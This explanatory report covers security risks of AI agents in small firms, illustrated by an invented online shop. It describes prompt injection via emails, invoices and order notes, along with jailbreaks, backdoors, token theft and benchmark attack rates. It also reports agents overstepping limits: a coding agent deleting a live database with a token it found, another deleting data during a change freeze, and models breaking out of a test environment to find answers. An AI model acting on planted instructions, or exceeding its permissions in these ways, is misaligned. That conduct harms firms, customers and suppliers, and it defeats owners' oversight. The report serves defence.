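# AI agents in small businesses as a way in for attackers

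## What an AI agent in a small business can read and do

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model to decide on actions and carries them out in other software. A small business here means one with fewer than 250 staff, the usual European limit, though most have far fewer. Small businesses use agents to answer customers, sort email, enter invoices and change orders. To do this, an agent needs access to the firm's mailbox, customer records and order system, and sometimes to its accounts. It also has to read text that strangers send in. This combination is a security problem because an outsider who can influence what the agent does may be able to use whatever access the firm has given it.

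### From a chatbot to an agent

The model in an AI agent takes in text and produces text. Claude, from Anthropic, and GPT, from OpenAI, are well-known examples. A chatbot is a model with a chat window. When a customer asks when the shop opens, the model writes an answer, and nothing else in the firm changes. If the answer is wrong, the customer may arrive when the shop is closed. An agent is a model connected to tools, which are functions it can call, such as "look up order" or "send email". With the right tools, an agent can respond to a complaint about a late parcel by issuing a refund.

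The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued jointly with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, distinguishes agentic AI from generative AI. It describes generative AI as producing content for people to use, and agentic AI as working inside other software and acting there without a person stepping in. Whoever sets up an agent defines its "triggers", the conditions under which it starts work. A new email can be a trigger, so an agent may read a stranger's message and act on it when nobody is in the office.

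Here is one cycle, for a customer who writes that order 4417 has not arrived:

1. Text comes in. The agent's software assembles one long text for the model: the firm's standing instructions, a list of tools with a short description of each, and the customer's email.
2. The model chooses a tool. It writes a short structured request, in effect "look up order 4417". This is still only text, and nothing has happened in the order system yet.
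3. The tool runs. Ordinary software passes the request to the order system together with a stored access token, a digital key that lets one program use another on the firm's behalf without a password. The order system checks that the token is valid and covers order lookups. It does not check who wrote the email.
4. The result returns. The order's contents, address and delivery status go back to the model as more text, below the email. The model then calls another tool, writes a reply or stops.

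An agent may call the model two or three times to handle a simple enquiry. The model receives the firm's instructions and the stranger's words in the same stream of text. This makes prompt injection possible, which means getting a model to follow instructions placed in text that the firm only wanted it to process. The order system applies the same permissions to every request that carries the token, regardless of which email prompted the request.

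A connector is software that links an agent to another system. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools and data to models. To connect a mailbox, for example, someone at the firm usually clicks "connect", logs in and accepts a list of permissions. The mailbox provider then issues a token, which the agent's software stores. The connection typically keeps working after that person logs out, until the token expires or someone cancels it.

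An agent's reach is everything its permissions allow it to read, change or send. Its attack surface is all the points where an outsider can influence or enter the system, including the inbox, the chat window, any web page the agent reads, the connectors, the stored tokens and the vendor's software. The five countries' agencies warn that every component added to an agent widens this surface. Web search, one of their examples, does so by bringing text from unknown authors into the model's input.

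### What small firms connect agents to

A small firm would want an agent mostly for five jobs. The connections below are typical, but they vary with the product and the permissions the owner granted.

| Job | What the agent reads | What it connects to | What it may be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support desk | Customer emails, web chat | Ticket system, customer records, orders | Replies, order details, refunds |
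| Inbox assistant | All incoming mail, calendar invitations | Mailbox, calendar, contacts, shared files | Sent and deleted mail, meetings |
| Bookkeeping | Supplier invoices, receipts, bank feeds | Accounting software | Bills, supplier details, draft payments |
| Order handling | Orders, courier notices, stock lists | Shop platform, courier, warehouse | Addresses, order status, stock levels |
| Website coding | Code, bug reports, technical pages on the web | Code store, hosting account, sometimes the live database | The website, including its checkout |

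A firm can easily give an agent more access than its job needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention an email assistant that can write to any inbox, and a calendar bot that sees everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In a longer scenario, an organisation gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts so that it can work smoothly, and reviews those permissions only once, on the day it switches the agent on.

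An agent's reach also depends on what the firm already keeps online. According to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 52% of small and medium-sized firms in the EU bought cloud services in 2025. Of all the businesses that bought them, 85% used them for email and 72% for storing files. Larger back-office systems, such as enterprise resource planning software that links stock, purchasing and accounts, are rarer. The Brussels Times, in *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*, reports from Eurostat data that 41% of small enterprises use this software, compared with 89% of large ones. The mailbox is therefore a likely first system for a small firm to connect to an agent.

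Most AI in business still does simpler work than an agent can do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 American businesses and found AI mostly in sales and marketing (52% of the firms that use it) and least in distribution, production and sourcing. Where workers use generative AI, the most common task is writing or editing. A person who reads a draft before sending it checks the model's output before it reaches anyone else, and an agent with a "send email" tool can remove that check.

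### How many small firms use AI

The newest official figures by firm size come from the United States, where the Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, averages the six latest rounds for each size of firm. British figures come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), which covers only businesses that handle digitised data. Eurostat and Ireland's Central Statistics Office have figures for 2025.

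| Source | Period | Smaller firms using AI | Firms with 250 or more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison, from US Census data | Six rounds to early October 2026 | 1–4 staff: 23.3%; 5–9: 21.1%; 10–19: 22.1%; 20–49: 23.8%; 50–99: 27.9%; 100–249: 33.5% | 40.7% |
| ONS | June 2026 | 0–9 staff: 28% | 49% |
| UK government | October 2025 to January 2026 | Up to 9 staff: 41%; 10–49: 51%; 50–249: 58% | 82% |
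| Eurostat | 2025 | Under 250 staff: 19% | 55% |
| Central Statistics Office | 2025 | Small: 17.2%; medium: 28.6% | 57.7% |

Large firms use AI the most everywhere, but the smallest American firms have begun to adopt it. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau reported in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) that AI use was still below 20% among firms with four or fewer employees and had not changed significantly since December among firms with fewer than 20. Around 14% of retail firms used AI, which was below the national average.

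The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found in *Empowering Small Business* (2026) that 66% of American small businesses say they use AI, about three times the Census figure. Much of such a gap can come from how the question is asked. The Census question covers only a fortnight, and the ONS points out that asking senior executives whether their firm uses any AI at all gives higher numbers than asking about direct use in particular functions. The ONS also found that 55% of British employees use AI for work or education, while only 35% of businesses with ten or more staff report using it. Part of that difference may be tools that staff have signed up to by themselves, and an owner who doesn't know about a tool can't limit what it connects to.

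None of the surveys in the table separates agents from chatbots. The US question listed "virtual agents" only as one example of AI. Since October 19 the question has used the term "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, and its examples again include customer-service agents. The ONS has categories for large language models, image tools and robotics, but none for agents. Ireland's nearest category is AI for automating workflows or assisting decisions, which 6.2% of enterprises use. The UK government's survey counts customer service chatbots, which 6% of firms with 10 to 49 staff use, but these may or may not be able to view or change an order.

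*AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked 3,500 businesses with at least five employees about agents by name. It found that 16% used AI and 7% of those used "agentic AI", or roughly one business in a hundred. That figure is a weak guide to the present because the interviews took place between February and May 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology. The details about agent users come from only 59 firms. In follow-up interviews, very few businesses could define how agentic AI works, so some may have had an agent without knowing the term or claimed one they did not have.

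Whether AI is built into a firm's own systems is a better indicator of exposure. In the UK government's survey, 51% of firms with 10 to 49 staff used AI, and 31% of those users said their AI tools were part of existing business software, such as an office suite, a customer database or a finance system. That is about one in six firms of this size. Many of these tools only summarise or draft, but they already have access to the firm's data, and a change of setting or a software update can turn them into agents.

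### What sets small firms apart

A firm with a dozen staff normally has no security team to check a new agent's permissions and watch its activity, as a company with thousands of staff can. The Australian Signals Directorate says that small businesses may lack strong data security or clear rules for handling data because their resources and expertise are limited, in a guide written with New Zealand's cyber security centre and an Australian small business association. Even across EU businesses of all sizes, Eurostat found that only 36% had written documents on their security measures in 2024. One very small British firm told DSIT's interviewers that its decisions on AI were "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary" because of its size.

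Small firms also tend to buy their AI ready-made. Of the 59 agent users in DSIT's survey, which included larger firms, 65% had bought external software or a ready-to-use system. "We're just not technically smart enough to try and create our own," a small retailer said. A home-made agent would probably be worse, but buying one leaves the vendor to decide which permissions the product requests and which actions need a person's approval, and a busy owner is likely to keep those defaults. Similarly, the Australian guide says that whether an AI provider trains its models on a customer's data can depend on a setting or the type of subscription, and that a weakness in the provider's own systems can also affect the small firm.

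Shared accounts make this worse. If three people log in to the shop system with the same administrator password and one of them connects an agent from that account, the agent's token may carry administrator rights, far more than it needs to answer customers. The activity log then shows the actions of all three people and the agent under one name, so nobody can easily tell which of them was responsible for an odd entry.

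In DSIT's survey, 84% of businesses using AI said that people check at least some of its output. In a firm of twelve, the person checking may well be the owner, who also set up the agent, approves refunds and pays suppliers. Larger companies split this work so that whoever changes a supplier's bank details cannot also release the payment. Small firms often have too few people to do that, and an agent that prepares both steps for the same approver further reduces whatever separation they have.

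Being small does have one advantage. An owner with eight business systems can list every connection to them in an afternoon, which no large company can do.

### The example shop

An invented online shop with 12 staff serves as the running example from here on. It holds 40,000 customer records and ships 150 orders a day, or about 55,000 a year. Nobody on the staff works in security. The owner bought a ready-made agent to take over customer service and some of the supplier paperwork, and it reads five kinds of text:

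| Text | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Customer emails | Anyone who has the shop's address |
| Web chat | Any visitor to the website |
| Supplier invoices | Suppliers, and anyone who sends a document that looks like an invoice |
| Product reviews | Customers, or people posing as customers |
| Staff messages | The 12 staff, who sometimes paste in text from outside |

Four of the five are outside text, meaning that someone outside the firm could have written them. The staff messages are safer, but they can still contain outside text, such as when an employee copies a customer's complaint into a message to the agent.

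The agent can read customer records, read orders, change delivery addresses, issue refunds, send email from the shop's address and edit supplier details. Its access token covers the records of all 40,000 customers because any of them might write in, and nothing in the set-up limits it to the customer whose email is open. Supplier details include each supplier's bank account. The agent cannot pay suppliers, but the owner pays into whatever account the record shows.

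Each permission has an ordinary use. A customer who has moved house needs a new delivery address, and a supplier that has changed banks needs a new account number. But one agent reads all five kinds of text, with all six permissions available each time. That makes thirty possible pairs of text and permission, and the shop has a use for only some of them. A supplier's invoice should never lead to a customer refund, and a product review gives no reason to edit a supplier's bank details.

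## Attacking the model and attacking the business through its agent

If a forged invoice leads the shop's agent to replace a supplier's bank account number with a criminal's, the shop will lose its next payment to that supplier. The model behind the agent is unchanged, and the company that developed it has lost nothing. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of research on attacking AI, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that most studies still concentrate on the language model, although it is only one component of an agent.

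In an attack on the model, the attacker tries to make it behave in ways its developer or operator tried to prevent, or to find out what it contains. In an attack through the agent, the attacker tries to read, change or take a firm's records, money or systems by using the permissions the firm gave its agent. The two kinds of attack differ in their goals but share some techniques, because tricking the model is one way to attack the firm.

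### What an attacker can do to a model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for these attacks under the number AI 100-2. Its 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, covers both predictive AI, such as a spam filter, and generative AI. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, what the attacker can control, how much the attacker knows and what the attacker wants, which can be to:

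- stop other people from using the system;
- make it produce wrong output that suits the attacker;
- obtain private information, such as training data or the documents a model is working with;
- get round limits that the owner has set on its use (for generative AI only).

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input, often in a way people don't notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers have made image-recognition systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a generative model to produce output its developer tried to block. Many jailbreaks exploit the tension between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse harmful requests.

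Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. Developers collect training text from huge numbers of websites, and an attacker may be able to buy some of their addresses and replace the content. This can create a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a word or phrase that changes the model's behaviour whenever it appears.

Extraction attacks get information out of a finished model. If a model has memorised part of its training data, someone who supplies the beginning of a passage can sometimes get the rest, including email addresses and phone numbers. Other queries reveal the model's design. Vassilev and colleagues describe research that recovered the internal values of one layer of commercial models just by sending them questions.

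The example shop has little to lose from most attacks on the model itself. It didn't train the model, so it has no training data to leak and no secret design for a rival to copy. If the model in its agent is easy to jailbreak, the shop shares that problem with every other customer of the same developer.

The NIST taxonomy covers some attacks on businesses, including prompt injection. One of its examples is an email assistant that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. But it excludes failures that involve no attacker, as well as attacks on the platforms that AI runs on, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to ordinary cybersecurity. A firm that used the taxonomy as its only checklist would miss stolen access tokens and accidents.

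### The two kinds of attack compared

| | Attack on the model | Attack through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | The model's behaviour, its design, its training data | The firm's records, money and systems |
| Where the attacker starts | With access to the model, or a way to influence its training | With a way to send the agent text, a stolen token, or control of software the agent uses |
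| Who suffers | The developer, people whose data the model memorised, anyone harmed by its output | The firm, its customers and its suppliers |
| What counts as success | Forbidden or wrong output, or information about the model | Copied records, missing money, changed or deleted data |
| Who can fix the fault | Mainly the developer | The firm, its agent vendor and the providers of the connected systems |

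Researchers often measure an attack on a model by its success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. The shop's owner can't calculate a financial loss from that rate, because one success might produce a silly reply to a customer or a copy of every customer record, depending on what the agent can access.

The last row of the table is good news for a small firm. The shop can't retrain a model, but if the product allows it, the owner can take a few minutes to withdraw the agent's permission to edit supplier details. The agent then can't change the supplier's bank details in response to the forged invoice.

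### Three ways to compromise an agent

An outsider has compromised an agent when it acts for them or when they can use its permissions themselves. They can compromise it with outside text, stolen tokens or altered software.

An attacker can use outside text by writing something that the agent will read and the model will treat as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, in which the attacker is the person using the system, from indirect ones, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the system reads for someone else. A hostile visitor typing into the shop's web chat makes a direct attack, and the sender of a doctored invoice makes an indirect one. The difference matters little to the shop, because in both cases a stranger's words reach a model that can use the shop's permissions.

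An attacker who copies the agent's token for the order system can send requests to that system without going through the model, and the system will accept them. Tokens can leak from a laptop, a settings file or the vendor's servers.

An attacker can alter something the agent depends on, such as a connector, an update or the model itself, while the owner still sees the product they bought. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, points out that systems built on language models inherit the threats to ordinary software and add new ones. Its examples include compromised plugins. Software around a model can also leak data even if nobody has tampered with it. The review cites a problem in ChatGPT's open-source components that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details.

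An attacker can combine these routes. For instance, planted text might get an agent to reveal a token, which the attacker could then use directly for as long as it stays valid.

### Cases that are hard to place

Suppose a visitor gets a shop's chat agent to insult the shop's own products, then posts the result online. This is an attack on the model, because only the model's output went wrong. The owner is embarrassed, but the shop's records and payments are unaffected. If the same visitor talks the agent into issuing an undeserved refund, that is an attack on the business through its agent, even if the visitor's wording is almost identical. Without permission to issue refunds, the agent could only have promised the money.

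Extracting the system prompt, the firm's standing instructions to the model, is usually an attack on the model too. These instructions are hard to keep secret. In research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of models and test data. The leak matters more if the instructions contain a password or the amount below which refunds go through without a check. Similar requests can also extract other material the model is working with, including database rows, so an attacker could steal customer records through the agent if the rows contain them.

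An attacker who uses a stolen token never interacts with the model, as in the 2025 theft of tokens from Drift, a sales chat product. This still counts as an attack through an agent. The attacker's access exists only because the firm connected an agent, and the damage is the same as if the agent had sent the requests.

A model sold with a hidden backdoor can be used to attack both the model and the business. The seller has poisoned the model, so the shop that installs it is installing altered software. If the trigger phrase makes the agent send customer records to a stranger, the target is the business. Testing may not reveal the backdoor, because the model can behave normally in every test that lacks the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues also report that backdoors can survive further training, including safety training.

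### The database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. No attacker was involved. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system for trying out changes. It ran into a login problem.
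2. It looked for another access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
3. The token also allowed far more than that. With it, the agent told Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete a storage volume. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.
4. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

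The next morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours.

Crane wrote before anyone knew whether the missing data still existed. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the deletion and reports that the company has since recovered the database. Tom's Hardware also reported that the data was back, apparently in full. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the route the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route too.

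The two sides disagree about whether Railway let customers limit what a token could do. Crane says it did not. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced too much access. On either account, PocketOS was storing a token that gave access to everything, but believed that it gave access only to its domain settings.

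The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. According to Crane, the agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which is the "confession" in Crane's title. A model can write such a list about any events in its context, so the list is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. It does show that the rules were in place and did not prevent the deletion. Fortune (2025) reported a similar case from July 2025, in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's database during a declared freeze on all changes.

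These deletions belong in a small firm's security planning even though they were not attacks on a model or through an agent, because an attacker with the same access could have caused the same damage. Anyone who had copied the PocketOS token from its file could have sent the same command.

### How often agents do damage without an attacker

There is no reliable count of such cases. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), by Halamish and Tokarev of the data security company Cyera, is the largest attempt. They collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with an AI model and then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, and in 188 of those an AI system did harm without any outside attacker.

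There are reasons for some caution about their figures. The breakdown by type adds up to 218 cases, which matches neither total. It includes 65 deletions of data or code, 30 disruptions of services or physical systems, and 19 cases of financial harm. Some of their examples come from complaints that individual users posted on a software site. They say that PocketOS lost some data permanently, which Railway's account contradicts. They found a steep rise in cases from December 2025, after only 27 in the previous eleven months, but nobody knows how many agents were running in either period. The count shows that this kind of damage happens repeatedly, but a small firm can't use it to estimate its own risk.

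Similarly, Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that about two thirds of enterprises surveyed by the research firm EMA had seen agents go beyond what they were supposed to do. However, an agent can act out of scope without causing damage, and enterprises are usually much larger than a twelve-person shop.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* argues that security guides have neglected these accidents because the guides are written with attackers in mind. For example, all seven failure modes that Microsoft added to its list for AI agents in 2026 involve an attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is fair, and the scope of the NIST taxonomy supports it.

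### Why testing the model is not enough

A vendor may tell the shop's owner that the agent's model did very well in security tests. That is useful, but it can't replace a threat model, which is a structured account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, by which routes, and what the firm does about each.

The harm from an attack on an agent depends on the agent's permissions. Two shops might use the same model, one to look up orders and the other to issue refunds as well. The model's test score is the same for both, but a successful attack can cost the second shop money through refunds, which the first shop's agent cannot issue. The people who test a model don't know what each customer will connect it to. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) makes the same point about larger companies, which can no longer rely on safety tests of the model alone and also need to know what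 an agent might do once they connect it to their business.

Some attacks also work despite a good test score. Cryptographers can prove that certain methods are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no such proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use today, so developers adopt defences because they seem to work in practice. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues concluded that no available defence fully protected against prompt injection. Newer models may resist it better, but an agent's model still receives the firm's instructions and text from strangers together.

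Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Against a model that resists 99.9% of attempts (*p* = 0.001), an attacker has a 9.5% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and a 63% chance after 1,000. Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same failed message again may achieve nothing, and a shop that notices the attempts can block the sender, but attackers can also learn from each failure and change their approach. Vassilev and colleagues warn that tests may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can do.

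An attacker can spread those messages across many shops. If 10,000 shops use the same agent, one message to each would produce about ten successes at the same rate. A small firm can therefore be at risk even if it is too unimportant for anyone to attack a thousand times.

Finally, some routes bypass the model. How hard the model is to trick makes no difference to an attacker who has stolen a valid token or altered a connector to copy everything that passes through it. Moia and colleagues conclude that a security assessment should cover every part of a system, including its databases and its links to other software.

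Testing still helps to estimate *p*, which an owner needs to judge the danger from outside text. The rest has to come from the threat model, including how much damage one successful attack would do and which attacks would never reach the model.

### Would better models solve the problem?

One might object that this problem is temporary. AI models are improving quickly, and a much better model might recognise planted instructions almost every time and never delete a database by mistake. In that case, an owner could reasonably wait for it.

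The objection is partly right. If the success rate of prompt injection fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, 1,000 independent attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of at least one success. The attack would then be a minor worry for a shop with 12 staff. But a better model would not invalidate a stolen token or repair an altered connector.

Some attacks through text work without tricking the model into following a stranger's instructions. A criminal can send an email saying that a supplier has changed banks and giving the new account number. The email needn't contain anything suspicious. A better model might advise the owner to phone the supplier, but neither it nor a careful human bookkeeper can tell from the email alone whether the claim is true.

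More capable models have not reliably stayed within their limits either. PocketOS was using a flagship model, and more recent models have gone further. TechTarget describes a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to a test. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which went unnoticed for months. OpenAI's models were working on a cybersecurity challenge when they broke out, so the case is weak evidence of how often a customer service agent will misbehave. It is still evidence against relying on a model's capability alone to keep it within its limits.

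Better models also encourage owners to hand over more work. If the shop's agent makes fewer mistakes, the owner may let it issue larger refunds or pay suppliers without approval. The expected loss from an attack is its chance of success multiplied by what a successful attack would cost the shop. If attackers succeed a tenth as often but take twenty times as much each time, the expected loss doubles.

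## How text from outsiders becomes instructions

A customer can email the example shop to ask for a refund, and the agent should read that request and decide what to do. The email can also contain a sentence telling the agent to refund a different order or send a list of customers to a stranger. Prompt injection succeeds when the agent acts on that sentence as if the owner had written it.

### One sequence of text

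Suppose an email asks about a late parcel and ends with a paragraph made to look like a note from the shop's management, which tells the agent to refund somebody else's order. A successful attack runs like this:

1. The agent's software joins the owner's standing instructions, the list of tools and the email into one long text. It usually puts markers between the parts.
2. The software cuts this text into tokens, which here means words or pieces of words (access tokens are unrelated), and turns each one into a number. The owner's words and the stranger's words become the same kind of number in a single sequence.
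3. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, given everything in the sequence so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the step.
4. If the planted paragraph has shifted those probabilities far enough, the new tokens spell out a request to the refund tool.
5. The agent's software receives a correctly formed request and issues the refund.

Developers train models to give the owner's instructions priority over anything in an email, and the markers in step 1 help with this. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the email, and the priority is a tendency the model learned from examples. No part of the model checks who wrote a token before that token affects the output.

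Writing a rule into the instructions doesn't create that separation. The security vendor Reco planted a false internal note in a customer record and gave an unrelated task to a sales agent running Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026. The agent's instructions were to treat such fields purely as data and flag any attempt to direct it, but it followed the note and searched for another company's deals. This is one staged example from a firm that sells protection, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

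### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection someone gives the agent instructions by talking to it, while in indirect injection someone plants them in text for the agent to read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

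An attacker using the web chat reads every reply and can adjust the next message within seconds, whereas one who plants text in an invoice may never learn whether the agent read it. Email falls in between, because a support agent normally writes back. But planted text can reach an agent that strangers can't talk to, such as one that only staff use.

David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 and links to a blog post from that September by the programmer Simon Willison. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formally distinguishing direct from indirect attacks. Greshake and colleagues also demonstrated indirect attacks on real applications. From then on, it was clear that an attacker could target a business without having an account there, by getting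 text in front of its model.

### Where outside text enters the shop

Besides its five main kinds of text, the example shop's agent reads the orders and customer records it looks up, and customers wrote parts of those too.

| Where the text enters | What an outsider controls | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer email | Subject, body, attachments | When the email arrives |
| Web chat | Every message the visitor types | At once, and the visitor sees the reply |
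| Supplier invoice | All text in the document, including text too small or pale for a person to notice | When it enters the bill |
| Product review | The review and the reviewer's displayed name | When it summarises or answers reviews |
| Order form | Customer's name, address, delivery note | Whenever it looks up that order, perhaps weeks later |
| Staff message | Anything the employee has pasted in | When the employee asks for help |

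The delivery note on an order form is easy to overlook because an owner might well think of it as the shop's data. A customer writes the note, but it is stored in the shop's own database, and the agent receives it as the result of its own "look up order" request. Dziemian and colleagues put some of their test attacks in such places, including message and review fields in the results that tools returned.

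An invoice can contain words that the sender has hidden from human readers. A bookkeeper who opens the file sees an ordinary bill, but software that extracts the text may also pick up the hidden words. Checking the invoice by eye therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent received the same text.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection. SQL is the language that programs use to send commands to most databases. Suppose the shop's website has a box where customers type an order number, and a careless programmer builds the database command by adding whatever the customer types to the end of "find the order whose number is". A customer who types 4417 gets order 4417. An attacker can type a number followed by more SQL, such as a condition that is true of every order, and the database will return all of them,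 because it receives a single command with nothing to mark which part came from the programmer.

The cure is a parameterised query, which works in three steps:

1. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, which the question mark stands for here: `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?`
2. The database works out what the command does, which is to search one table and compare one column with one value. This structure is now fixed.
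3. The program sends the customer's text separately, and the database uses it only as the value in the gap.

An attacker who types the extra SQL now gets nothing, because the database looks for an order whose number is that entire string and finds none. The defence works against every input, including attacks nobody has invented yet, because the database never interprets the customer's text as part of the command.

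David C argues that a model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. A database handles commands and values differently, but a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can train it to rank instructions above data, or mark the data for it, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between the two. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

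The article suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high permissions that can be tricked into using them for someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but with a model, according to David C, they can only make the trick less likely or less harmful. This is why the NCSC strongly emphasizes limiting what an agent may do.

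Even if somebody invented a gap for models, the shop would still have a problem. In the order search, the customer's text never has to determine which command runs. The owner bought the agent so that customers' text could determine what it does. An email from someone who has moved house, for example, should lead to a change of address. An agent that treated every email purely as data could summarise the request but not act on it. The shop needs the agent to grant some requests from strangers and refuse others, depending on what each request means and who is making it.

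SQL injection took a long time to fade, even though a fix existed. People first described it in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. David C warns that businesses may repeat this by building AI into most of their software before accounting for prompt injection.

### How often attacks succeed

Recent figures come from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it benefits if businesses believe agents are easy to attack. It also promotes the benchmark by citing how often its attacks succeed against leading models, so it has a reason to prefer attacks that work.

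PromptArmor took its tasks from GDPval, an existing set modelled on professional work. An automated process then planted attacks in them, based on real attack chains that the company's researchers had discovered. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission. PromptArmor says it uses "deterministic verification" to check whether an attack worked, which normally means that fixed code, rather than another model, looks for the harmful result.

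These are some of the 22 results:

| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
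| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

An owner who buys a ready-made agent may not know which of these models it uses, and the choice could make a large difference. Even models from the same developer vary a lot, as the two from xAI do.

The order at the top of the leaderboard is less certain. Every rate is a multiple of 1/210, which suggests 210 results per model. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon failed five times and Gemini 4 Argon nine times, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Fable 5.2 would have failed 21 times, which is harder to attribute to chance.

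The leaderboard is also labelled "k=5", where k usually means the number of attempts. PromptArmor may have run each case five times and averaged the results, which would make 2.4% the chance of success per attempt. Or 2.4% may be the chance of at least one success in five attempts, in which case the chance per attempt would be about 0.5%.

Dziemian and colleagues, a second source with different interests, ran a public contest through Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. They worked with British and American government institutes and several AI developers, some of whose models were among the targets. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make an email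 assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary, which would otherwise look ordinary.

About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used tools for jobs such as online retail and finance, the closest match to the shop's agent, and 2.5% of the time against coding agents. More capable models were not reliably safer. A model's score on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with its resistance to attack, and that correlation could have been due to chance. How the developer trained the model seemed to matter more.

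These models are now about a year old. In a November 2026 contest listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, although Gray Swan's contests mix jailbreaks with prompt injection. Results also depend heavily on who designs the test. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), a benchmark from the AI security company Alice, tested eight leading models in 147 business scenarios, and each model failed in most of them.

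### What the gains of 2026 change

The best evidence against the NCSC's pessimism comes from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The previous December, OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

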